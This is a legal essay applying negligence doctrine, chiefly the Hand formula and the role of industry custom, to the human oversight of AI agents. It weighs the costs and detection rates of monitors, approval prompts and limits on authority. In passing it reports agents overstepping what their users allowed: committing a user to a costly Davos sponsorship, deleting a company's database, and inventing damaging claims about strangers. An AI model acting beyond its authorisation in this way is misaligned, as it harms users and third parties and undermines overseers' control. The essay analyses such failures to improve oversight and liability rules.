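The case is *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The barge Anna C belonged to the Conners Marine Company and was carrying flour. On 4 January 1944 it lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. A tug called the Carroll came to fetch a different barge, and two men from the tug checked the Anna C's lines, adjusted them, and cast off a rope that joined the row to its neighbours. The lines soon gave way, and all six barges drifted downriver until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and later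 made up a story to explain his absence.

Conners claimed for its loss, and the companies behind the tug replied that Conners was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended. Hand considered the losses from the collision and the sinking separately. The bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the two men would have ignored his protests, so Conners could recover in full for the collision. But a bargee on board would have found the hole and called the tugs. If it was careless to leave the barge without him, Conners had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

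To decide whether Conners was careless, Hand looked at the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury that would result (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L, the expected harm. Hand held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges about. He did not decide whether someone had to be there at night, when the custom of the harbour might settle the matter. He also counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

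Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the formula should count only the harm a precaution prevents. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₁ to P₂, it prevents expected harm of (P₁ − P₂) × L, and a careful company takes it when B is less than that amount. In court, the claimant identifies a specific precaution that the defendant left out, and the parties argue about its cost and the further harm it would have prevented. A large safety budget is therefore no defence to leaving out a cheap and useful precaution, and the claimant cannot win just by showing that the defendant could have spent more. A company that repeats the comparison for each further precaution, and stops when the next one costs more than it saves, minimises the total of safety costs and accident losses.

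Juries rarely see the formula, which mostly helps lawyers and appeal judges organise the argument. Judges usually give juries the reasonable-person test instead.

### The arithmetic for an AI agent

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to run the refrigeration in a group of cold stores. The agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Five of them are serious errors that each spoil $20,000 of other people's food, so the expected harm is $100,000 a month.

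Paying staff to check every action before it takes effect would cost $50,000 a month, or $5 an action. The reviewers would catch 40 per cent of the serious errors and prevent $40,000 of harm. Because the review would cost $10,000 more than the harm it prevents, the company is not careless if it goes without. A monitor costs $2,000 a month and catches 60 per cent of the serious errors, preventing $60,000 of harm, so a company that leaves it out is careless. The $2,000 includes the cost of handling false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, staff must check about 100 a month, at a cost of $500.

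If the food is worth twice as much, each error costs $40,000 and the expected harm is $200,000. Human review on its own prevents $80,000 of harm for $50,000, so it passes the test. Once the monitor is in place, only $80,000 of harm remains. Reviewers who catch 40 per cent of that prevent $32,000 of harm, less than the $50,000 they cost, so adding them fails the test.

This last result depends on which errors people catch. If they tend to miss the same ones as the monitor, they prevent less than $32,000 of harm. If they catch more than 62.5 per cent of what the monitor misses, perhaps because they are good at the unusual cases that software handles badly, full review is worth paying for again. The company has to test the people and the monitor together to find out, because their separate detection rates don't show how many errors both miss.

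It also makes more sense for people to review the riskiest actions than to review everything. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 actions switch off a refrigeration unit, and that four of the five serious errors are among them. Checking those 200 costs $1,000. Even with the monitor already running and the food at its original value, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the errors the monitor misses prevent $12,800 of harm. A company that rightly rejected full review could still be careless for not reviewing those 200 actions.

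The company could also take away the agent's power to switch units off and pay staff $6,000 a month to do it. With the monitor in place, the agent's errors of this kind still cost $32,000 a month. If the staff made one such mistake every two months, the change would prevent $22,000 of harm a month, far more than the $6,000 it costs, and nobody would need to review the 200 actions.

| Precaution | Loss per error | Monthly cost | Further harm prevented | Required? |
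|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of everything, no monitor | $20,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Monitor alone | $20,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Human review of everything, no monitor | $40,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Human review of everything, added to the monitor | $40,000 | $50,000 | $32,000 | No |
| Human review of 200 risky actions, added to the monitor | $20,000 | $1,000 | $12,800 | Yes |
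| Staff switch units off instead of the agent, added to the monitor | $20,000 | $6,000 | $22,000 | Yes |

Limits on an AI system's authority, such as a spending cap or a delay before a deletion becomes permanent, do well in a cost-benefit analysis because they do not depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Their main drawback is lost convenience for the company, which a court can estimate more easily than a detection rate.

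### Where the sums stop helping

In practice, a company often has no idea what P is. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes making deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that companies could estimate the probability from each other's experience. Until something like that exists, a company can at least run its agent in a test environment and count the errors. Testing is also a precaution with a cost and a benefit. A company that could have learned its error rate for a few thousand dollars but chose not to should get little sympathy when it argues that nobody knew the rate.

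This calculation is harder for very large losses. Suppose an agent could cause $10 billion of damage. If the chance is one in a million a year, the expected harm is $10,000 a year, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year isn't worth the money. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year, and the same safeguard is clearly required. No practical amount of testing would distinguish those two agents. The company also has a reason to favour the lower estimate, because it could never pay $10 billion and would lose only what it owns. The second Wagon Mound case held that a small risk of disaster should not be ignored without a good reason. That rule is more useful here than multiplication because it puts pressure on the company to explain why it left the safeguard out.

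Some scholars reject the idea that reasonable care is a matter of costs and benefits. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) contrasts economic theories, in which negligence law exists to reduce accidents efficiently, with theories of corrective justice and civil recourse, in which it exists to put right a wrong that one person did to another. Someone who sees negligence law as a way to right wrongs can object that the cold-store company is treating its customers' losses as if they were just its own costs.

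The English case Bolton v Stone (1951) shows the practical difference. A ball hit out of a cricket ground injured Bessie Stone in the road outside. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the risk was too small to make the club liable. But Lord Reid added that the difficulty of precautions should not count in the club's favour. If people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk to others, he said, they should not play it there. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a defendant may always omit a precaution that costs more than the expected harm it would prevent.

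Htin uses the formula anyway because it turns a vague corporate duty into decisions about spending. That is a fair reason when the harm is spoiled food, but when the harm is a death, jurors may punish a company whose documents show it weighing lives against the cost of a software licence, even if the arithmetic was right.

### How much a human approver catches

Under the Hand formula, a person who approves an agent's actions is worth only the harm they prevent. Someone who reviews actions all day may prevent less than 40 per cent of the harm, so their approval may not make the agent safe, though many companies would say it does.

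Psychologists describe two relevant human weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, even when evidence contradicts it. Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to spot anomalies as they watch passively for long periods. As evidence of automation bias, Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The result is striking, but the sample was small, and people in a smoky corridor have less time to think than someone approving payments at a desk.

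The problem is worse when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Serious errors in the cold-store example are rarer still, at one in 2,000 actions. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour, $5 pays for seven and a half minutes. A full-time reviewer who spent that long on each action would see a serious error about once every six weeks. The volunteers were also looking for something they could recognise, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether an instruction that looks normal will have a bad result in a system they may not know well.

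Trained professionals have the same trouble. Htin discusses Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots did not notice what the engine instruments showed. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover. One accident proves little about how often this happens, but pilots have far more training in monitoring machines than most people who approve an agent's actions.

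Approval prompts for AI agents require attention only in short bursts, which may help, but people may also start approving them out of habit. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, builds a standard of care around such prompts but concedes this risk and says researchers need to run controlled experiments to test it. Without waiting for those experiments, a careful company can measure its own reviewers' performance by adding a few known errors to their queue each month and counting how many they stop. This costs very little, and airport security managers do much the same when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans.

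Reviewers also need the power to act. Hand did not blame the absent bargee for the barges breaking loose, because the men on the tug would not have listened to him. A night manager who sees an agent's mistake but cannot stop it is in the same position, so a company cannot count that manager as a precaution.

### Two cars and their drivers

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver, whom Uber employed to take over when necessary, was streaming a television programme on a phone. According to Htin, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

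Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a badly designed system. The criminal case supports that description, since Arizona prosecutors never charged Uber. The civil side is less one-sided than Htin suggests. Uber paid the family, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, listed the company's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency among the causes of the crash. Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one. A lawyer for the family would have argued that the second person was a precaution Uber once thought worth paying for. Because Uber settled, no court decided whether removing that person was careless.

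A jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car from its limit of 45 miles an hour to 62, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

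McGee admitted that he had not been watching. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial, contains the most useful facts for anyone who relies on human oversight. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the fatal trip, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of the system. The car had also detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but had sounded no alarm about them.

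The claimants' experts proposed some fairly cheap alternatives, such as disabling automatic steering for a week after three lockouts or blocking Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways, but the software let McGee turn it on elsewhere. The federal road-safety regulator, which had studied other Autopilot crashes, criticised a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". In other words, the car did so much of the driving that people stopped paying attention, and Tesla did too little to regain their attention.

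Tesla had serious arguments. People crashed at that junction without Autopilot, and drivers reached for their phones long before it existed. One of the claimants' experts conceded that she had no study showing that Tesla drivers looked away more often than other drivers. Tesla also argued that the law does not require manufacturers to build cars that tolerate every kind of human error. Judge Beth Bloom accepted that McGee was responsible for driving safely, but held that a jury could find that both he and Tesla had substantially contributed to the crash. She let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go forward, the latter partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

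In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025). McGee had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists what Tesla has to pay: $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside because the evidence "more than supports" it.

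Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief on 9 July urging the judges to reverse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes a brief that the Chamber and its allies filed the same day. In an argument about custom, the Chamber objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the car industry.

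The design and warning claims in Benavides were for strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, so the verdict does not establish what reasonable oversight is in negligence law. But one of Florida's two tests for a defective design is close to the Hand formula, since the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The same kind of evidence would also be useful in a negligence case, because a company that relies on a human to supervise a machine can usually see how that human is doing. If its logs show a reviewer approving every request within two seconds for three months, the company has a warning about the reviewer, just as Tesla had 23 warnings about McGee. It should respond by retraining the reviewer, cutting the workload or reducing what the agent can do.

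### Proposals for making review work

Htin argues that laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the person has the attention and technical understanding needed for oversight. Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the system around what people can do. Some designs would deliberately slow the person down. For example, a judge using sentencing software would write down reasons before seeing the software's risk score, and would have to reconcile the two if they differed. Other designs would show the reviewer when an input was unlike the model's training data. Staff would also practise handling failures, because people who have only seen a system work are badly prepared for it to fail.

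Developers would have their own duty to supply a system that people can oversee, and both companies would have to monitor it after release. Htin wants courts to presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard of risk management. This presumption would change the law much more than the rest of the proposal.

The duty on deployers fits existing negligence law well, but it would be harder to apply than Htin suggests. Htin writes that the breach will be "mathematically evident" if a company skips cheap design steps and someone suffers a serious harm. But the Hand formula also depends on how much harm those steps would have prevented. A company could complete a 36-question checklist on human-AI collaboration, one of the tools Htin recommends, and still have reviewers who catch nothing, while a company that skipped it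 could have excellent reviewers. Courts should give more weight to measured detection rates than to paperwork on design.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard focuses on the software. The agent would have to describe any action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties, and get a person's confirmation before taking it. It would also have to show how uncertain its recommendations are, check periodically that it is still pursuing what the user wanted, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for technically risky steps, like running a command or reaching the network. Those checks would not necessarily stop an agent from signing its user up to an expensive contract.

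In Yao's main example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. A prompt for his approval before the agent accepted any payment terms would have added almost no burden and would very probably have stopped the deal, since few people would approve that sum without thinking.

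Confirmation therefore works best when it is rare and the stakes are obvious. But Yao's list of high-risk actions is broad. Almost every email an agent sends affects a third party, so a company that asked for confirmation each time would be back to full review by tired people. The cold-store figures suggest asking for confirmation where errors are concentrated and expensive, and leaving the rest to monitors and limits on authority.

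Users can often turn confirmations off. In Yao's view, a user who knowingly does so after a clear and specific warning may have to share the blame for what follows, but that choice would not excuse a design that lets the agent do anything at all. Yao gives the example of a user who allows an agent to "send replies autonomously" but has not agreed to let it invent damaging claims about strangers. The distinction matters most to outsiders like the bookseller, who never agreed to any of the agent's settings.

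European legislation already requires some of what Htin wants. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Htin's complaint that such laws require only a human presence therefore understates what the Act requires. It is more plausible as a prediction about practice, because knowing about automation bias does not cure it and the Act sets no minimum rate for detecting errors.

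Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent running the pumps in a single office block would probably fall outside it. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not bind American courts, but a claimant could cite it to show that developers can design for effective oversight.

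### When nobody could have checked

Some AI systems find patterns that people cannot see, and some agents act faster than anyone can read. Selbst thinks negligence law will often fail the people such systems injure. He writes mainly about tools that advise a human decision-maker, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor. If the doctor cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one, more care would not have helped, and Selbst points out that no theory of negligence imposes liability then. The errors become statistical certainties built into the technology, and injured people regularly lose. Htin describes the same problem using the Hand formula. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of having doctors verify it "effectively approaches infinity".

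A deployer's lawyer will argue that the company was not careless for failing to review the agent's actions, because no human could have reviewed them in time. That argument is sound, but it covers only one precaution. However high the burden (B) of human review, it does not change B for a spending cap or for keeping the agent out of a particular system. The company chose what authority to give the agent, usually weeks or months before the accident and with plenty of time to think. A court should ask whether a careful company would have given the agent that authority, knowing that nobody could check how the agent used it.

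Courts hesitate to call an activity careless in itself. Nobody wins a negligence case by showing that the other driver's trip was unnecessary. But courts routinely judge how an activity was carried on, and complaints against a deployer are usually of that kind, though the deployer could say they criticise its decision to use an agent at all. The bookseller can argue that the property company should have kept the agent out of the old maintenance mailbox, or fitted a switch that starts the pump when water rises, whatever the agent has done. Such a switch costs a few hundred dollars and works at two in the morning. She does not need to argue that the company should have run the building without AI.

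The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open whether the law should expect less monitoring of a system that acts too fast for people to review, or fault the decision to use it. The Hand formula allows either result, depending on how the benefit of letting the system act without asking compares with the expected harm. If that freedom saves $6,000 a month and exposes other people to $32,000 of expected harm, being unable to review the system's actions is a reason to withdraw the freedom. Selbst worries about a rule that would let people shed their duties by buying a fancier computer, and a rule that let a company use its own agent's speed as an excuse would have that effect.

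The answer can also favour the deployer. Suppose the tumour detector finds many cancers that doctors miss but makes a few harmful mistakes that no one could catch. A careful hospital would first look for cheap ways to limit the damage, such as a second scan before surgery. It would still use the tool if some mistakes remained, because more patients would die without it. A patient harmed by one of those mistakes would probably have no negligence claim against the hospital, even though it knew somebody would be harmed.

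## When does what the industry does become what the law requires?

Few companies will do these calculations before they deploy an agent. Most will copy similar companies and, if something goes wrong, argue in court that they followed the usual practice of their trade, which lawyers call custom. Learned Hand also wrote the leading American opinion on how far custom protects a defendant, in another case involving barges.

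### Two tugs and a forecast

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on the way to New York, in fair weather around midnight on 8 March. The next day they met a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank after their crews had been taken off.

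Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter behind the breakwater a few hours earlier. Three of their captains testified that they had received the weather reports the government broadcast twice a day from Arlington. The Hooper and the Montrose each had a radio, but the sets, one of them home-made, belonged to the tugs' captains and neither worked properly. Both captains admitted at trial that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast.

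The tugs' owner replied that no law required tugs like these to carry a radio. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), Judge Coxe of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that industry custom created a duty to supply working radios. One captain had said that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had a radio, and Coxe found the practice almost universal.

Hand heard the appeal in 1932, and Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprints his opinion. He read the same evidence and found no custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left that to their crews. He still held the tugs unseaworthy, or unfit for the voyage, because a reliable radio cost little and gave warnings that a captain could get in no other way. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people do, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that courts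 must finally decide what is required. The barges were also in bad condition, so the tugs' owner had to pay for only half the loss of each barge.

If the captain's figure was right, most tugs had a radio, but most owners had not paid for it. The case is often retold as one in which most tugs had no radio. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes going without one as common practice. The difference between tugs having radios and owners supplying them would matter in a case about AI oversight. Suppose that engineers at most companies glance at their agents' logs when they have time, but only one company employs people to read them. Coxe would probably find a custom of reading logs, and Hand would not. Either judge could still find a company careless if nobody there read them.

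### Why departing from custom hurts more than following it helps

Under the modern rule, custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. New York's highest court explained how custom serves as evidence in Trimarco v. Klein (1982). Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented apartment in 1976 when the sliding glass door shattered and cut him badly. The door was made of ordinary glass that looked the same as safety glass. Landlords had been using shatterproof materials for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s, and the building's manager agreed that by 1965 it was customary to use them whenever a door needed replacing.

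In principle, the court treated both sides alike. A defendant may use compliance with an accepted practice as evidence of due care, and a claimant may use a departure from it as evidence of carelessness if the departure caused the accident. In either case, the jury must still decide whether the practice was reasonable, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else".

In practice, evidence of industry custom helps claimants more than defendants. If other landlords fit safety glass, the jury learns that the precaution exists, that people in the business can afford it, and that the defendant knew or should have known about it. Those facts are most of what the claimant needs to prove breach. A landlord who proves that everyone else fitted ordinary glass has shown only that he was no worse than they were, and the claimant can call an expert to say that they were all careless. The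 claimant also doesn't have to show that the whole industry takes the precaution. Some tug owners had thought a radio necessary and others had not, and Hand was content to say that the first group was right.

Following custom still helps a defendant, since jurors may hesitate to condemn a whole trade. Departing from it is not always careless, though. A company that removed its approval prompts and instead took away the agent's power to delete anything would have a good defence, because the replacement is safer. A claimant who relies on custom must show a fairly well-defined practice in the defendant's own line of business, so what AI developers do with their agents is weak evidence of what a landlord with three office blocks should do. The bookseller would need evidence about other companies that let agents run buildings.

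### Doctors and the glaucoma test

For most of the twentieth century, doctors, unlike tug owners, were not negligent if they did what others in their profession customarily did, and a jury could not decide otherwise. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two usual justifications, that jurors cannot judge medical practice for themselves and that doctors can be trusted to put their patients before their income. Courts applied similar rules to lawyers and other professionals.

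The most famous exception is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had glaucoma, in which pressure inside the eye gradually destroys the optic nerve. Her ophthalmologists had treated her for years before they measured the pressure in 1968, when she was 32. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. They argued that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because the disease is so rare at that age, and nobody disputed that custom. The court held them negligent as a matter of law, leaving only damages for a jury to decide.

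The court reasoned that the test was cheap, simple and harmless, and would have saved her sight. The disease affected about one in 25,000 people under 40, so at, say, $5 a test, doctors would spend $125,000 to find each case. That may well be worth it to prevent blindness, but the court did not count the cost of following up healthy patients whose eye pressure looked high. A court that ordered every company to install a monitor without asking about its false alarm rate would make the same mistake.

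Washington's legislature responded with a statute on the standard of care for health professionals. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's supreme court held that the Helling rule had survived the statute. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983) measured an increase in pressure tests on patients under 40 at clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, far from Washington. An optometrist who had read about Helling would have had an obvious reason to start testing, so a court that refuses to follow a custom may end up creating a new one. However, a comparison over time cannot prove that the ruling caused the increase.

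Few courts went as far as Helling, but many moved in its direction. Peters counts 12 American jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on medical custom by 2000, and another nine that asked what a reasonable doctor would do. One practical reason is that an expert witness usually doesn't know what proportion of doctors would have done what the defendant did. Custom can also protect bad medicine. By Peters's account, cancer specialists were so sure of the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation, that they prevented trials of it for decades, and it turned out to be worthless. Relying on custom also created a legal risk for doctors who adopted a better treatment early.

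In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that drops the old rule. Under the new definition, doctors take reasonable care if their peers, working in similar conditions, would consider the treatment competent. A jury can therefore find that a common practice fell short if experts testify that competent doctors would not accept it. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard, but lawyers who represent patients objected strongly. The compromise says only that prevailing practices are usually competent. According to the abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), states may adopt the change slowly, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

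### Should AI developers be judged like doctors?

Choi thinks there is a case for giving AI developers the old medical rule, because practices are changing quickly, experts disagree about them, and a single standard of reasonableness may be too hard to extract from so many kinds of company and product. Under a customary standard, a developer who follows a recognised minority school is safe from liability even if the majority thinks that school is wrong. Suppose some developers rely on monitors that read an agent's reasoning, while others distrust those monitors and limit the agent's permissions instead. A jury applying ordinary negligence could find either group careless, but under the customary standard it could not do so as long as both approaches had a real following.

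Choi adds that this would not amount to self-regulation. Experts would have to testify in open court about the industry's practices, and some practices would be bad enough to condemn without expert testimony. Cybersecurity bodies already compile lists of the worst practices, and Choi would like someone to do the same for AI development.

This argument is in tension with another part of the same essay, where Choi gives two reasons to expect developers to reach a consensus. There are few of them, and they build their commercial systems with broadly similar methods. If that is right, ordinary reasonableness should work well enough and developers don't need special treatment.

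The bigger difficulty is trusting the industry to set its own standard. In 1985 the Arizona Supreme Court explained that doctors could set their own standard, and car engineers could not, because doctors set theirs mainly to protect the public and not for "increased profitability". An AI company racing its competitors to release an agent looks much more like the car maker, and it has no licence to lose. Unlike patients, who choose their doctors, the people its agents injure are often outsiders who never chose the company. Peters argues that even in medicine the picture of the unselfish country doctor is out of date, because so many doctors now work under financial pressure.

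A better argument for deference is that jurors are untrained, and Fathom made a version of it about AI. Peters, who advised the restatement's drafters, has some evidence against it. Patients win only 10 to 20 per cent of the jury trials in which independent medical reviewers rate their claims as weak, and only about half of those that reviewers think they should win. Jurors who are unsure seem to favour the doctor. Jurors may be less generous to a technology company, though, and the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla suggests they can be very hard on one.

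The new medical standard may suit AI better than either of the older ones. It would judge oversight by what competent people in the field regard as acceptable, which could differ from what their employers do. Safety staff at AI developers might all agree that nobody should give an agent the power to delete backups, even though most of their companies allow it. A pure custom rule would protect those companies, but under the restatement's test the staff's opinion would count against them. Professional status would also expose developers to more liability, because malpractice claims are an exception to the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses, and clients could sue for those losses.

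### How a habit hardens

The bathroom door in Trimarco shows how a practice gains legal weight. Some landlords began using safety glass in the early 1950s, and others copied them. National safety organisations and federal agencies published bulletins about the danger of plain glass. The American National Standards Institute defined safety glazing. In 1972 New York passed a law, effective July 1973, requiring safety glazing in new bathroom enclosures, with criminal penalties for violations. An expert described this history to the jury and testified that by 1976 the old door no longer met accepted safety standards.

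The steps need not come in that order, and an insurer can take the place of a legislature by refusing to cover companies that lack the precaution. According to research on nuclear power cited by Kierans and colleagues, insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly looked at how well an operator was governed, not just whether it met the regulatory minimum. In some trades, a regulator's guidance does much to turn industry practice into a legal requirement, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's does for American securities firms.

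Different forms of AI agent oversight have reached different points along this path, and approval prompts are at the copying stage. A claimant injured by a coding agent that never asks permission can point to Claude Code and Codex, which do. The agent's developer could hardly call the feature impractical when its competitors offer it. But prompts before shell commands don't show that it is customary to ask before an agent makes a payment or operates a pump. And if most users turn the prompts off, there may be a competing custom of working without them, though for the reasons Hand gave, that custom would be a poor defence.

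Action logs, which record what an agent did and when, are closer to being a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. American law is less consistent, but software companies have kept logs for decades for their own purposes, and a company whose agent moves money without leaving a record would struggle to find an expert witness to defend it.

Monitoring of internal use is newer. It covers the agents that a developer's own staff use, including unreleased models. Kierans and colleagues cite concerns that developers may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with shrinking human oversight and out of regulators' sight. In September 2025, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to extend safety reviews to some large internal deployments. That same month, before the industry had much of a custom for the law to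 copy, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency services office.

As signed, SB 53 also gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and the deletion of PocketOS's database would almost certainly not have qualified. A claimant would need evidence other than SB 53 to show that careful companies report near misses of that kind.

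### What the written standards contain

Courts will probably hear most about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already have legal force through negligence law, because American courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. They are right that courts can use standards this way, but "force" is a strong word, since a jury may consider a standard and then disregard it.

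NIST's framework is also too general to decide many cases. Choi points out that NIST lists broad values such as safety, accountability and fairness, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment", and admits that experts do not agree on how to measure those values. Two developers could both claim to follow the framework even if one's monitor catches 40 per cent of harmful actions and the other's catches 95 per cent. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, has a similar limitation. It sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and an auditor can certify that the company meets them, but the certificate does not show how many harmful actions the company's reviewers stop.

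Kierans and colleagues describe a more useful standard from aviation, DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the life of aircraft software so that authorities can audit it. They want NIST to move in that direction by having companies record the trade-offs they made between risks, and why. Those records would help careful developers show what they had considered, and would be just as useful to plaintiffs suing careless developers.

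### When a handful of companies make the custom

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, whereas the Atlantic coast had many tug owners. Custom is harder to identify in such a small group. If three of five firms take the same precaution, a lawyer could argue either that it is the majority practice or that it is a coincidence. But the small number makes it easier to prove that a company knew about a precaution. The companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so none can plausibly claim that it didn't know about a rival's safeguard. One adopter may also be enough to show that a precaution is feasible, as the single tug company with radios did.

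The small number also makes custom a weaker defence. Five companies can lag together more easily than five hundred, especially when each is afraid of falling behind the others. In its updated Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change and to keep its own safeguards more protective. This is understandable as business planning, but it would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the danger to other people.

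A practice at the largest companies does not automatically bind small ones. A start-up with six employees cannot staff a monitoring team around the clock. But it can buy a monitoring tool or give its AI agent fewer powers, and if it did neither, a court would want to know why.

### Using a company's own policy against it

Published safety policies are tempting evidence because they are more specific than NIST's guidance. If a developer announces that a person will approve every irreversible action by its agents, and an agent then deletes a customer's records without approval, the claimant's lawyer will read the announcement to the jury. Och sees this danger in ambitious public promises.

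Courts have generally declined to treat a company's own rules as the legal standard. In Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's safety manual tended to show what care Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may set itself rules stricter than the law requires and should not lose a case because it did so. Jurors could consider the manual, but they had to judge Wal-Mart by what a reasonable person would do.

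This seems the right approach to AI policies as well. A company's policy is good evidence that it knew of a danger and thought a precaution workable, but it does not prove that every careful company would take that precaution. The rule also matters for incentives, because if each promise became a legal minimum, lawyers would advise developers to promise nothing. Och advises that companies should still have policies, but ones that are realistic, matched to the level of risk and demonstrably carried out.

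A legislature can make developers' safety promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million if they fail to follow it. A developer may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law does not make a failure to follow the framework proof of negligence in a private lawsuit.

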